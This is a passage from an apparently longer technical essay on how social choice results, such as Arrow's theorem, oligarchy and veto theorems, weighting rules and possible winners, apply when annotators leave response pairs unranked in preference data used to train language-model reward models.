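Pini, Rossi and colleagues (2008), in *Aggregating Partially Ordered Preferences*, prove that absolute majority gives a transitive group ranking whenever the annotators' orderings meet either of two conditions. It then also satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, respects unanimous preferences and has no veto holder, a combination that their own version of Arrow's theorem rules out for a wide class of rules on unrestricted orderings. (The absence of a veto holder requires at least three annotators. With two, an absolute majority means both of them, so each has a veto.)

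Both theorems hold because any two absolute majorities share at least one member, since each contains more than half of the annotators. So if one absolute majority ranks x over y and another ranks y over z, at least one annotator ranks x over y over z. In the running example, only annotator 1 ranks both a over b and b over c.

One of the conditions is generalized triple-wise value restriction, which extends the economist Amartya Sen's condition for complete rankings. Sen's version requires that every set of three options include one that nobody ranks first among the three, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last. Suppose three responses differ only in length and each annotator prefers responses closer to their own ideal length. Then nobody ranks the medium one last, and the condition holds. The generalized version requires incomplete orderings to meet Sen's condition however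 one fills in their gaps.

To see why this secures transitivity, suppose absolute majorities put x over y and y over z, but no absolute majority puts x over z. The first two majorities overlap, so some annotator ranks x over y over z. More people rank x over y than x over z, so somebody ranks x over y without ranking x over z, and one can complete that ordering as z, x, y. Likewise, somebody ranks y over z without ranking x over z, and one can complete that ordering as y, z, x. Across these three rankings, every option appears in every position, which the condition forbids. The running example fails the condition before anyone fills in a gap, because annotators 1, 2 and 3 already hold three such rankings of a, b and c.

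The other condition is that the orderings be non-chaining, meaning that no annotator ranks three options in a row. Among any three options, an annotator may leave all of them unranked, rank one pair, or put one option above the other two without ranking those two against each other. Pini and colleagues also allow the reverse, with one option below two that aren't ranked against each other, but not in the same dataset as orderings with one option above two.

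If absolute majorities put x over y and y over z, at least one annotator belongs to both majorities and must rank x over y over z. Under this condition no annotator ranks three options in a row, so the group ranking contains no chains and is trivially transitive. The argument doesn't use the ban on mixing the two shapes, so the theorem holds without it. All five annotators in the running example fail the condition, because each ranks at least three options in a row. Even annotator 4, who has two gaps, ranks a over b over d.

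Non-chaining orderings produce a transitive group ranking partly because that ranking contains very few comparisons. A group ranking without chains can place some responses above others, but it can never order three responses as best, middle and worst.

### How often could annotation data meet these conditions?

A dataset with two responses per prompt, like MultiPref, meets both conditions trivially, because both concern sets of three. The conditions are harder to meet with larger sets. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI asked labelers to rank four to nine responses at a time for InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF. A ranking of four responses contains chains, so only value restriction could hold there.

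Value restriction is easy to meet when responses clearly differ in quality. In the running example, every set of three that includes d meets it, because nobody ranks d first. It is harder to meet when people rank the responses differently. If five annotators ranked three responses at random, the condition would fail 32% of the time, and with ten annotators it would fail 86% of the time. But only about 7% of random groups of five produce a majority cycle. A dataset that fails the condition may therefore still have a majority ranking without cycles, so a developer would learn more by checking for cycles directly.

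Real annotators agree more than random ones, but not necessarily in the neat patterns that theorists study. According to the survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022), real-world data can be expected to fit strict restrictions only rarely. The survey's examples of these are narrower than Sen's condition, value restriction. One is single-peakedness, the pattern in the response-length example, and data can fail it while still meeting value restriction.

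Gaps make the generalized condition even harder to satisfy. An annotator who leaves three responses entirely unranked could complete them in any of six orders. Three such annotators are enough to violate the condition, however the others rank the responses, because their completed orderings could form Condorcet's cycle. Pini and colleagues therefore recommend this theorem for annotators with few gaps and similar views, and the non-chaining theorem for annotators who rank very little.

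Some datasets are non-chaining by design. For Community Alignment (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*), people in five countries picked the best of four responses. Each pick puts one response above three others and leaves those three unranked against each other. The dataset has at least ten annotators on each of 2,582 prompts, which is enough to aggregate. Two other well-known datasets, PRISM and Anthropic's HH, have one annotator per prompt.

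However, the theorem adds little when each annotator picks just one of four responses. Only annotators who pick x rank x over y, so x beats y by an absolute majority only if more than half of all annotators picked x. When ten people split four, three, two and one among the responses, absolute majority doesn't rank any response over another. Relative majority, which ignores the gaps, orders the responses by number of picks, so it gives more information and never produces a cycle. The gaps are also not evidence of incomparability, because annotators were never asked how the other three responses compare.

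Conflict can be more common when the voters are criteria instead of people, as when a developer scores responses against several principles. The nearest evidence comes from benchmarks. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters that rank language models. Using three measures at a time, it found majority cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of general knowledge. But a subject counted if any three of six measures produced a cycle among any three models, so there were many chances to find one. Speed and accuracy also conflict more predictably than two people's opinions do.

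### Weighting annotators by how much they rank

Majority rule decides one pair at a time, which is how it ends up with cycles and broken chains. Terzopoulou and Endriss, in *Aggregating Incomplete Pairwise Preferences by Weight*, study rules that choose a whole ranking at once. If annotator i ranks nᵢ pairs, each of those comparisons gets a weight w(nᵢ), and the rule selects the ranking R with the highest score:

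score of R = sum over annotators i of w(nᵢ) × (number of i's comparisons that agree with R)

A gap adds nothing to any ranking's score, but it can change the weight of the annotator's other comparisons.

Constant weights count every comparison equally, so the rule selects the ranking that agrees with the most comparisons, as Kemeny's rule does. Inverse weights give each of annotator i's nᵢ comparisons a weight of 1/nᵢ, so every annotator has a total weight of one.

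In the running example, annotators 1, 2 and 3 each rank six pairs, and annotators 4 and 5 each rank four. Inverse weights therefore give each comparison from annotators 4 and 5 a weight of 1/4 and each comparison from the others 1/6. All the leading rankings put d last, so comparisons with d don't affect their order and the table leaves them out.

| Ranking | Score with constant weights | Score with inverse weights |
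|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 7 | 1.33 |
| b, c, a, d | 6 | 1.08 |
| c, a, b, d | 6 | 1.08 |
| any other order of a, b and c, then d | at most 5 | at most 0.92 |

Both rules select a, b, c, d. They avoid the cycle by putting a over c, as repairing absolute majority would have done.

In other cases the two rules can produce different winners. Suppose two annotators rank four responses as x, y, z, w, and a third ranks only one pair, y over x. Constant weights put x first, but inverse weights put y first, because the third annotator's single comparison then counts six times as much as any one comparison from either of the other two.

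Terzopoulou and Endriss identify a principle behind each choice. For constant weights, it is restricted majoritarianism, which requires the group ranking to follow the relative majority on any pair of options that nobody compares with anything else. This requirement is modest because such pairs can't be part of a cycle, but only constant weights satisfy it. If comparisons from long lists counted even 3% more than those from short ones, 50 annotators with long lists could outvote 51 with short lists.

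Inverse weights are the only ones that satisfy a principle called single splitting. Suppose one annotator reports only a over b, another reports only c over d, and they agree to each report both comparisons. The principle requires that this agreement not change the result. Constant weights would double each comparison's total, whereas inverse weights give each annotator half a vote per comparison, so the totals stay the same.

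The protection covers only annotators whose lists are the same length. If one annotator has one comparison and the other has two, pooling them cuts the weight of the single comparison from 1 to 2/3. No weights protect against every pact, and none satisfy both restricted majoritarianism and single splitting.

The better choice depends on why some annotators rank fewer pairs. Inverse weights equalise the influence of people who did different amounts of work. In Anthropic's HH dataset, 115 annotators supplied 169,352 comparisons, or nearly 1,500 each on average. Constant weights give the most prolific annotators the most influence, but the published dataset doesn't identify who made which comparison, so its users can't reweight it. When annotators rank few pairs because they find the rest incomparable, inverse weights oddly give someone who can't weigh candour against comfort more influence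 over every other question.

Developers already use a similar weighting when they train reward models. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs and a ranking of four contains 6, so prompts with more responses would otherwise dominate training. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers therefore divide each prompt's loss by its number of pairs, which also reduces overfitting. This equalises the weight of prompts rather than annotators, and its effect on gaps depends on which pairs the code counts. Dividing by the number of possible pairs leaves an annotator's remaining comparisons with their usual weight, but dividing by only the number of pairs the annotator ranked gives each of those comparisons more weight, as inverse weights do.

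If the rule has to produce a single winner instead of a ranking, Terzopoulou and Endriss score each option by its weighted wins alone, so a gap counts the same as a loss. In the running example, a and b then tie under both weightings, because each has four wins against the other contested responses and b's extra loss doesn't count.

### Filling in the gaps

A different approach is to complete each annotator's ordering and then apply an ordinary voting rule. Puppe and Tasnádi (2025), in *Aggregating Incomplete Lists*, require a complete group ranking because somebody eventually has to choose. They show that if some fixed method of filling gaps always produces a transitive majority ranking, then majority rule on the completed orderings treats annotators equally and respects unanimity, although the resulting ranking depends on the method used to fill the gaps.

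In the running example, annotator 4 ranks a over b, so c could go above them, between them or below them. Annotator 5 ranks b over c, which leaves three places for a. The two rankings together therefore have nine possible completions. Majority rule ranks a over b over c in four of them and produces the cycle in the other five.

Instead of trusting one method, a developer can consider every completion. Kathrin Konczak and Jérôme Lang introduced the relevant concepts in 2005. A possible winner is an option that wins in at least one completion, and a necessary winner is one that wins in all of them. Under plurality, where each annotator votes for their top option, only the top places matter:

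| Annotator 4's top | Annotator 5's top | Votes for a, b, c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 3, 1, 1 | a |
| a | b | 2, 2, 1 | a and b tie |
| c | a | 2, 1, 2 | a and c tie |
| c | b | 1, 2, 2 | b and c tie |

If ties count as wins, a, b and c are all possible winners and none is a necessary winner. If they don't, only a is a possible winner. *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners Given Partial Orders* (Xia and Conitzer, 2011) treats these as separate problems because an option can fail to be a necessary winner even when no other option could win outright.

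The winner is even more uncertain under Borda count, since each of a, b and c wins outright in at least one of the nine completions. For example, c wins if annotator 4 puts it first and annotator 5 puts a below c. Fitted rewards follow Borda count and put a first, but any of the three responses could be the true winner if the annotators have hidden preferences on the pairs they left unranked.

One can check the completions by hand when there are three contested responses, but this can become impractical when there are many. *Spatial Voting with Incomplete Voter Information* (2023) reports that finding possible winners is NP-complete under Borda count and every other pure scoring rule except plurality and veto, which means that nobody knows a fast method for all cases. Xia and Conitzer show that the problem stays hard for Borda count and several other rules even when each annotator has only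 a few gaps. They also give a fast method for finding necessary winners under all scoring rules. A developer can therefore check efficiently whether the gaps leave the Borda winner in doubt, even without a fast way to list every response that could win instead.

A developer can also use the two concepts to decide when to stop asking questions. In *Computing possible and necessary winners from incomplete partially-ordered preferences*, Pini, Rossi and their co-authors point out that once the possible and necessary winners are the same, no further answer can change the outcome. Until then, only comparisons between possible winners are worth asking about. In the running example, no more questions about d are needed. Under plurality, the useful questions are whether annotator 4 prefers a or c, and whether annotator 5 prefers a or b.

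All of this assumes that annotators have preferences about the pairs they left unranked. Annotators 4 and 5 instead find the pairs incomparable, so none of the nine completions describes what they think. Possible winners would be the right tool if they just hadn't seen the pairs yet. Pini and co-authors allow for both cases by letting one ordering contain both missing and incomparable pairs.

### Gaps as missing evidence about a true ranking

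The maximum-likelihood view assumes that the options have a true ranking, which annotators perceive imperfectly. Aggregation then means finding the ranking that makes the recorded comparisons most probable. Xia and Conitzer's *A Maximum Likelihood Approach towards Aggregating Partial Orders* extends this view to incomplete orderings. In its models, an annotator has some probability of ranking each pair correctly, ranking it wrongly or leaving it incomparable, independently of the other pairs. The resulting voting rules include generalizations of Kemeny's rule and Borda count.

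In a simple case, every recorded comparison is correct with probability p, where p is above one half, and gaps occur at random. If a ranking agrees with A of the recorded comparisons and contradicts D of them, the probability of the data is proportional to

p^A × (1 − p)^D

The gaps drop out of the formula. A + D is the same for every ranking, so the most probable ranking is the one that constant weights give. For the five annotators, that ranking is a, b, c, d.

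This approach also shows how weak the evidence is. If p is 0.7 and all rankings are equally likely beforehand, the ranking a, b, c, d has only about a 43% chance of being the true one. The formula also treats each annotator's comparisons as independent, which they aren't. For example, once annotator 1 has ranked a over b and b over c, a over c follows, so that comparison adds no new evidence.

Gaps may not occur at random. If annotators skip pairs more often when the responses are close in quality, a gap is evidence that they are close. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model in preference training is a form of maximum-likelihood estimation, so it requires a choice about how to count gaps. Dropping them treats them as missing evidence, while recording them as half-wins treats them as evidence that the two responses are equally good.

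The view suits questions with a correct answer, such as which of two programs runs or which dose of a drug is safe. Annotators who disagree about these have made mistakes, and adding more competent annotators should bring the estimate closer to the truth. The view suits most preference data less well. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the pairs on which annotators clearly disagreed in MultiPref (39% of the dataset) and HelpSteer2 (24%). They sorted samples of these pairs by hand according to the causes of disagreement, and a pair could have several. Errors in the responses contributed to 14% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, while different preferences about response length contributed to 38% and 44%. Other common causes included formatting and ambiguous prompts.

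The samples were small, and the researchers who sorted them agreed only moderately about causes. But if a third of disputes come from differences in how much detail people like, it is hard to justify treating the losing side as mistaken. The same study found that standard reward models do roughly that, giving one response nearly as large an advantage when annotators disagree as when they agree.

The maximum-likelihood view can accommodate some conflicts of value. *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* notes that the truth may itself contain cycles when options differ on several measures of quality, and it develops a model that allows for them. The model doesn't assume a true ranking, but it still assumes that there is a truth about each pair. For the annotator torn between a candid reply and a comforting one, there may be no such truth to estimate. Hiring more annotators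 would then measure more precisely how many people prefer each reply, but it would not show which reply is better.

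## Does leaving pairs unranked escape Arrow's theorem?

Arrow's theorem assumes that the group ranks every pair of options, including pairs like the candid and comforting replies, where there may be no right answer. Annotators can leave such a pair unranked, so perhaps the group should too. If the group ranking can be a quasi-ordering, Arrow's other conditions no longer require a dictator. But they still require at least one annotator to have a veto, so a rule that treats annotators equally has to give every annotator a veto.

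### The intersection rule

Under the intersection rule, the group ranks one response at least as high as another exactly when every annotator does. The rule gives a result for any combination of orderings, and it meets all of Arrow's conditions except completeness:

- Transitivity: if everyone ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then everyone ranks x at least as high as z, so the group does too.
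- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how annotators rank x and y.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, then everyone ranks x at least as high as y and nobody does the reverse, so the group strictly prefers x.
- Non-dictatorship: with two or more annotators, one person's preference for x over y has no effect if someone else prefers y.

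Pini and colleagues, who call this the Pareto rule, use it to show that the conditions are compatible even when annotators have gaps.

In the running example, all five annotators put a, b and c above d, so the group does too. It ranks no other pairs because at least one annotator disagrees with each link in the majority cycle. Annotator 2 prefers b to a, annotator 3 prefers c to b, and annotator 1 prefers a to c. Leaving these pairs unranked removes the cycle, but the annotators' 11 comparisons among a, b and c then produce no ranking.

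### Why somebody must hold a veto

Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, proved that rules that leave fewer pairs unranked are unattractive. His theorem covers a finite number of people with complete rankings of three or more options. If the group ranking is always a quasi-ordering, and the rule satisfies unrestricted domain, independence and weak Pareto, there is exactly one oligarchy.

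If every member of the oligarchy strictly prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y, whatever everyone else thinks. If even one member strictly prefers x to y, the group cannot rank y at least as high as x. So when two members have opposite preferences, the pair stays unranked.

Annotators 1, 2 and 3 have complete rankings, and they show what different oligarchies would produce:

| Members of the oligarchy | Group ranking of a, b and c | Pairs ranked, out of 6 |
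|---|---|---|
| 1 | a over b over c | 6 |
| 1 and 2 | b over c | 4 |
| 1 and 3 | a over b | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | c over a | 4 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | none | 3 |

Weymark describes this as a trade-off between spreading power widely and ranking as many pairs as possible.

His proof uses decisive coalitions. A coalition is decisive if, for every pair x and y, the aggregate ranking places x strictly above y whenever all the coalition's members strictly prefer x to y. By weak Pareto, the coalition of all annotators is decisive. Because there are finitely many annotators, there is a smallest decisive coalition, G.

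The proof must also first show that a coalition is decisive on every pair if it wins on one pair when everyone else disagrees. Suppose a coalition wins on x over y in this way. Let its members rank x over y over z, while everyone else ranks y above both x and z. The group ranks x over y because the coalition wins that pair, and y over z because everyone agrees, so by transitivity it ranks x over z. This holds however the others rank x against z, so the coalition decides x over z by itself. Repeating the argument shows that the coalition is decisive on every pair.

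Now suppose that some members of G prefer x to y and others don't. Weymark places a third option, w, as follows:

| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Members of G who prefer x to y | x over w over y |
| Members of G who prefer y to x | y over x over w |
| Members of G who are indifferent | x and y tied, both over w |
| Everyone outside G | w over y |

By independence, the position of w cannot affect how the group ranks x and y. All of G's members prefer x to w, so the group does too. If the group also ranked y at least as high as x, transitivity would put y over w. The members of G who don't prefer x to y put y over w, and everyone else puts w over y. By the preliminary result, those who put y over w would then be a decisive coalition smaller than G, which is impossible. So the group cannot rank y at least as high as x, and every member of G has a veto.

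There can be at most one oligarchy. If there were two, one would have a member who is not in the other, and the other could then decide a pair against that member's veto.

Arrow's theorem follows from this result. Any two members of an oligarchy can disagree about a pair, which leaves it unranked in the group ranking. So if the group ranking has to be complete, the oligarchy can have only one member, who is a dictator.

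Asking annotators for scores instead of rankings would not change the result. Weymark notes that the theorem also holds when preferences have strengths, provided that those strengths cannot be compared between people.

### Equal treatment leaves only the intersection rule

An oligarchy of only some annotators is hard to justify. Anonymity requires the result to stay the same when annotators swap orderings, so the oligarchy must include everyone.

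This almost determines the rule, but weak Pareto applies only when everyone strictly prefers the same response. If four annotators are indifferent between responses x and y and a fifth prefers x, weak Pareto allows the group to leave the pair unranked. Weymark therefore replaces it with strong Pareto. Under strong Pareto, if everyone ranks x at least as high as y, the group must too, and if at least one of them also strictly prefers x, the group must strictly prefer x.

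He then proves that the intersection rule is the only one left. Everyone has a veto, so the group can rank x at least as high as y only if nobody strictly prefers y. Since individual rankings are complete, everyone must then rank x at least as high as y. Strong Pareto requires the group to do so whenever everyone does. The group therefore ranks x at least as high as y exactly when everyone does, which is the intersection rule.

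### Ties instead of gaps

The philosopher Allan Gibbard had already proved a similar theorem in a paper written in 1969–70. The paper was not published until 2014, according to *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness* (Duddy and Piggins, 2016). Gibbard still required the group to rank every pair, but he required transitivity only for strict preferences, not for ties. The result is again an oligarchy, but here the group declares a tie when two members of the oligarchy disagree about a pair.

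Amartya Sen proved that if the rule also satisfies anonymity and strong Pareto, it must be the Pareto extension rule. This rule follows unanimous preferences and ties every disputed pair. For annotators 1, 2 and 3, it ties a, b and c and puts all three above d.

Those ties are harmless, but others make it impossible to assign consistent rewards. Suppose all annotators prefer x+, the candid reply with the corrected helpline number, to x, the uncorrected version, but disagree about whether either is better than y, the comforting reply. The Pareto extension rule ranks x+ over x but ties y with both, so y's reward would have to equal two different numbers. The intersection rule leaves y unranked against both, which is consistent with x+ being better than x.

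Duddy and Piggins find Weymark's approach more attractive than Gibbard's for a related reason. They think it is more reasonable to require a group's ranking to be transitive than to require it to be complete. The choice matters less if a developer only wants to know which responses are unbeaten, because Weymark shows that both approaches give the same set of unbeaten options (the maximal set) when no annotator is indifferent between any two options. For annotators 1, 2 and 3, that set is a, b and c.

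### When annotators have gaps of their own

Weymark's theorem doesn't cover annotators 4 and 5, because their rankings are incomplete. Endriss and Grandi (2016), in *Graph Aggregation*, extend the analysis to incomplete rankings by treating each ranking as a set of claims that one option is at least as good as another. They require the group to accept every claim that all annotators accept, and no claim that all of them reject. They also require that whether the group accepts a claim depend only on which annotators accept it. With three or more options, the rules that meet these requirements and always give a quasi-ordering are exactly the oligarchies, in which the group accepts exactly the claims that all members of some fixed coalition accept.

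The running example shows the main step of Endriss and Grandi's proof. Annotators 1, 3 and 4 rank a over b, while annotators 1, 2 and 5 rank b over c. If a rule lets both coalitions win, transitivity requires it to rank a over c, even though only annotator 1 does. So annotator 1 must be able to win alone on that pair. They prove that a coalition that can win on one pair can win on all of them, which would make annotator 1 a dictator. In general, the overlap of any two winning coalitions must also win, and the overlap of all of them is the oligarchy.

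Endriss and Grandi's independence condition is stronger than Arrow's. When a rule decides whether x is at least as good as y, Arrow's condition lets it distinguish annotators who prefer y from annotators who find the two incomparable. Endriss and Grandi's condition does not, because both kinds of annotator reject the claim that x is at least as good as y. Arrow's weaker condition might allow an unranked pair to count less against x than a preference for y.

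Eisermann uses the weaker condition and finds that leaving pairs unranked does not escape Arrow's theorem. A veto holder can block a claim by not accepting it, whether they oppose it or find the options incomparable. The weaker condition allows additional rules, but they differ in how they treat indifference. In one of his examples, voters 1 and 2 decide together. If 2 is indifferent, 1 decides alone, but if 1 is indifferent, 2 needs the agreement of voter 3. Anonymity eliminates these rules too, leaving only the intersection rule and a useless rule that declares all options equally good.

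An annotator who leaves a pair unranked can therefore block a ranking that nobody opposes. Suppose annotator 2 instead ranks a over b over c. Four annotators would then prefer a to b, and none would prefer b to a. But annotator 5 finds the two incomparable, so the intersection rule still leaves a and b unranked.

It seems more sensible to treat annotator 5 as abstaining. Under the no-objection rule, x beats y if at least one annotator prefers x and nobody prefers y. This gives the same strict preferences as the intersection rule when all rankings are complete, but transitivity can fail when they have gaps. With only annotators 4 and 5, for example, the rule puts a over b and b over c but leaves a and c unranked. Endriss and Grandi use the same pattern to show that a group cannot simply accept every claim that anyone makes.

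With three annotators, the no-objection rule can even produce a cycle. Suppose the first ranks only a over b, the second only b over c, and the third only c over a. No one ranks any of these pairs the other way, so the rule adopts all three rankings.

Another of Eisermann's results explains why this repair fails. Any rule that meets his versions of Arrow's conditions for complete rankings can be extended to incomplete ones in only one way. For the intersection rule, that means a gap blocks the group from ranking that pair. A developer who treats gaps as abstentions has to give up one of the conditions, which in the examples above is transitivity.

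This is awkward for real datasets, where most gaps exist because the annotator never saw the pair. If several annotators divide the pairs so that each pair gets one label, the intersection rule ranks nothing. The no-objection rule accepts every label, even when the labels form a cycle.

### Asking for only part of a ranking

Many developers could do without a full ranking if they knew which response was best. Pini and colleagues prove that requiring even this much of the group ranking gives some annotator a veto. In their theorem, the annotators' rankings and the group ranking may both leave pairs unranked, but in the group ranking either all the top options (those that no other option beats) must be tied with one another, or all the bottom options must be. With at least two annotators and three options, any such rule that respects unanimous preferences and satisfies independence has a veto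 holder.

The intersection rule meets the requirement in the running example because d is alone at the bottom. But it has to do so for every possible set of orderings. If the annotators also disagreed about d, the rule would leave all four responses unranked, and no response would be alone at the top or bottom.

Rewards always meet the requirement, because responses that share the highest reward are tied. Under Pini and colleagues' definition, when a veto holder prefers x to y, the group either prefers x or leaves the pair unranked. A reward model leaves no pair unranked, so the group must prefer x, which makes the veto holder a dictator.

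Letting annotators leave pairs unranked therefore doesn't escape Arrow's theorem if the output is a reward model. Any method of turning their orderings into rewards must have a dictator, violate independence or override unanimous preferences. Standard preference training violates independence and sometimes overrides unanimous preferences too.

The difficulty is greater than the theorem of Pini and colleagues shows. Eisermann's classification implies that, except under the useless rule that ties everything, there is a veto holder even if neither end of the ranking has to be settled. If one end must be settled, there can be only one veto holder, because two could rank all the options in opposite orders and the group would then rank nothing. Endriss and Grandi prove that, under their stronger independence condition, a rule that meets this requirement must be a dictatorship.

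The same argument applies to several weaker requirements. Endriss and Grandi point out that Arrow's impossibility still holds if the group only has to rank at least one pair whenever every annotator does. Cato (2018), in *Incomplete decision-making and Arrow's impossibility theorem*, similarly finds that no normatively desirable rule can guarantee at least one comparable pair for every set of individual preferences. Jon Doyle and Michael Wellman proved in 1991 that allowing the group to leave a pair unranked only if no annotator ranks it also requires a dictator, because two veto holders who disagree about a pair would leave it unranked.

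Choosing a set of winners instead of a ranking doesn't avoid the problem either. Pini and colleagues consider rules that respect a unanimous favourite and never drop a winner because annotators rank it higher. Under any such rule, there is at least one annotator who always has a top choice among the winners. Under the intersection rule, this is true of every annotator, so if fifty annotators have fifty different favourites, all fifty responses win.

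### How quickly unanimity disappears

Suppose there is a common answer on each pair, and each annotator independently gives it with probability 0.9. The probability that n annotators all give it is 0.9ⁿ:

| Annotators | Probability that all give the common answer |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.005 |

With fifty annotators, about one pair in two hundred would be ranked. For half the pairs to be ranked, each annotator would have to give the common answer 98.6% of the time.

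Some pairs are much easier than others, so real answers aren't independent in this way, and full agreement is more common. Suppose annotators give the common answer 99% of the time on half the pairs and 81% of the time on the rest, still averaging 90%. All fifty annotators would then agree on about 30% of pairs, nearly all of them easy ones. But many preference comparisons are hard. In MultiPref, even two experts disagreed on half of the pairs.

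Requiring unanimity can leave many pairs unranked even when there are few voters. If three principles of a constitution each favour the common answer 90% of the time, independently of one another, they will not all favour it on more than a quarter of pairs.

Hiring more annotators makes the problem worse, because each new annotator can remove a claim that one response is at least as good as another but can never add one.

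Under the intersection rule, a single careless annotator can undo much of the group's ranking. If a sixth person joined the running example and marked every pair as incomparable, the group would no longer rank even a, b and c above d. Ghafouri and colleagues found that more than 5% of annotators scored inconsistently. At that rate, a random panel of fifty has a more than 92% chance of including at least one such person, whose arbitrary answers would carry the same veto as anyone's considered judgment.

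Gibbard disliked these systems too. Duddy and Piggins quote him as saying that small oligarchies are undemocratic, while one that includes everyone is "paralyzed by the slightest controversy". Requiring slightly less than unanimous support for a claim would reduce the paralysis but could bring back cycles.

Duddy and Piggins suggest replacing yes-or-no group preferences with degrees. Under their proportional rule, the degree to which the group prefers x to y is roughly the share of people who do. If 49 of 50 annotators prefer x, the degree is 0.98, whereas the intersection rule would treat the pair the same as one that splits the annotators evenly. A dissenter can keep the degree below 1 but can't reduce it to 0, so the veto is much weaker.

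Whether this escapes Arrow's theorem depends on how transitivity is defined for degrees of preference. Suppose one person ranks z over x over y and another ranks y over z over x. The proportional rule gives x over y and y over z a degree of one half each, but gives x over z a degree of zero because neither person prefers x to z. The rule therefore fails transitivity if two positive degrees must always combine to give a positive one. Duddy and Piggins prove that requiring this version of transitivity brings back the full veto.

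The proportional rule does satisfy a weaker requirement, that the degree for x over z be at least the degree for x over y plus the degree for y over z, minus 1. Among the five annotators, with gaps counting as no preference, 60% prefer a to b and 60% prefer b to c, so at least 20% must prefer a to c. Only annotator 1 does, which is exactly 20%. But a table of such degrees contains much the same information as the win rates that developers use to fit a reward model, and it doesn't determine which response the model should give.

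### Agreeing not to judge

Gaps also raise the question of whether the group may rank x at least as high as y when no annotator does. The intersection rule never does this. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura (2025) call the condition that forbids it Pareto*, the dual of the ordinary Pareto condition, and show that it can be surprisingly demanding.

The people in this model are uncertain about the facts and consider a range of probabilities plausible. Such a person ranks one option at least as high as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every plausible probability. If neither option meets this test, the person leaves the pair unranked. The group has to form its preferences in the same way, with one utility function and one set of plausible probabilities.

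In their example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare the status quo with a reform. The status quo gives both of them a utility of 0. The reform's effects depend on which of two states of the world occurs:

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's utility from the reform | 30 | −70 |
| Bob's utility from the reform | −70 | 30 |
| Average | −20 | −20 |

Ann and Bob both think the probability of state A could be anything from 20% to 80%. At 80%, Ann's expected utility from the reform is 10, so she doesn't rank the status quo at least as high as the reform. At 20%, Bob's is also 10, so he doesn't either. Under Pareto*, the group therefore can't rank the status quo at least as high as the reform. But the reform lowers average utility in both states, so a group that weighs Ann and Bob equally must prefer the status quo.

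Kurata and Nakamura call Ann and Bob's agreement spurious because the two rely on opposite ends of the range of probabilities. They prove that when people's tastes are diverse enough, the group can satisfy Pareto* only by ignoring some people's tastes. It can give weight either to one person or only to people who all hold the same single probability, and sharing the same range of probabilities is not enough.

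The ordinary Pareto condition is less restrictive. Danan and co-authors, whose work Kurata and Nakamura build on, found that under it, a group can give weight to everyone's tastes as long as there is at least one probability that all its members consider plausible.

The intersection rule satisfies both conditions without ignoring anyone, but only because it doesn't require the group to have a single utility function. Such a function ranks every pair of outcomes that are certain, including pairs on which people's tastes conflict. As in Arrow's theorem, the impossibility depends on requiring the group to rank those pairs.

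One way out is to apply Pareto* only where people's tastes agree. Suppose Ann and Bob would both gain 30 from the reform in state A and lose 70 in state B, so it is worthwhile only if state A is at least 70% likely. Ann puts that probability between 60% and 80%, and Bob between 20% and 30%. Neither ranks the reform at least as high as the status quo, and this time the agreement is genuine. A group that used 80% as its only probability would wrongly favour the reform.

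Kurata and Nakamura prove that the group must keep a wide enough range of probabilities to avoid such results. Whichever plausible probability we pick from each person, the group's range must include some weighted average of our picks.

Even this restricted condition can conflict with a complete ranking. Suppose that people's tastes agree but nobody can compare x with y. The condition then requires the group to leave the pair unranked, but a complete ranking must put one above the other or tie them. A reward model would therefore violate the condition on any such pair. Kurata and Nakamura discuss having the group first form an incomplete ranking and then complete it by another method, such as weighing each option's lowest plausible expected utility against its highest.

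### Who decides the unranked pairs?

The best defence of the intersection rule is that every annotator accepts every claim in the group ranking, so a developer can present the ranking to all of them as their own view. The developer can also use the agreed comparisons to constrain another rule, as Ge and colleagues propose for linear rewards. In the running example, these comparisons reduce the 24 possible strict rankings of the four responses to the 6 that put d last.

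But a language model still has to respond to the prompt. The intersection rule doesn't determine whether it should give a, b or c, so the choice depends on something else, such as the model's tendencies before preference training. If the model gives b, it goes against the three annotators who prefer a to b, even though the group ranking never put b above a.

Vetoes also help annotators who like the model's default behavior more than those who want to change it. Suppose a model tends to write long answers, and 49 of 50 annotators want shorter ones. Under the intersection rule, one objection is enough to leave long and short answers unranked. If the model then keeps writing long answers, the one annotator who objected gets their way over the other 49, even though the rule formally overruled nobody.

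## Can a threshold between majority and unanimity do better?

Under the intersection rule, one objection leaves a pair unranked. An obvious remedy is to tolerate a few objections, so that no single annotator has a veto. In the earlier example of fifty annotators who each give the common answer 90% of the time, at most five dissent on 62% of pairs, and at most ten dissent on 99%.

Rankings approved one pair at a time can form a cycle. A cycle of k responses contains k pairwise rankings, and nobody with a transitive ordering can support all of them. Each annotator therefore fails to support at least one, so at least one of the rankings must lack the support of 1/k or more of the annotators. Cycles among k responses are therefore impossible if each ranking needs the support of more than (k − 1)/k of the annotators, a result that *Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules* (2018)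 traces to work from the 1960s and 1970s. That means more than two thirds for three responses, 90% for ten and 99% for a hundred.

If q votes from a panel of n annotators are enough to rank one response above another, the smallest number of responses that can form a cycle is n/(n − q), rounded up (*Bounds for the Nakamura number*, 2017). With five annotators, a cycle needs at least five responses if the threshold is four votes, but only three if the threshold is three votes.

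Ruling out cycles doesn't make the ranking transitive. If 80% of annotators rank x over y and 80% rank y over z, as few as 60% may rank x over z, so the first two comparisons can meet the threshold when the third doesn't. A developer can then add the third, which may overrule more people than the threshold allows, or withdraw one of the first two.

### Sorting options into tiers

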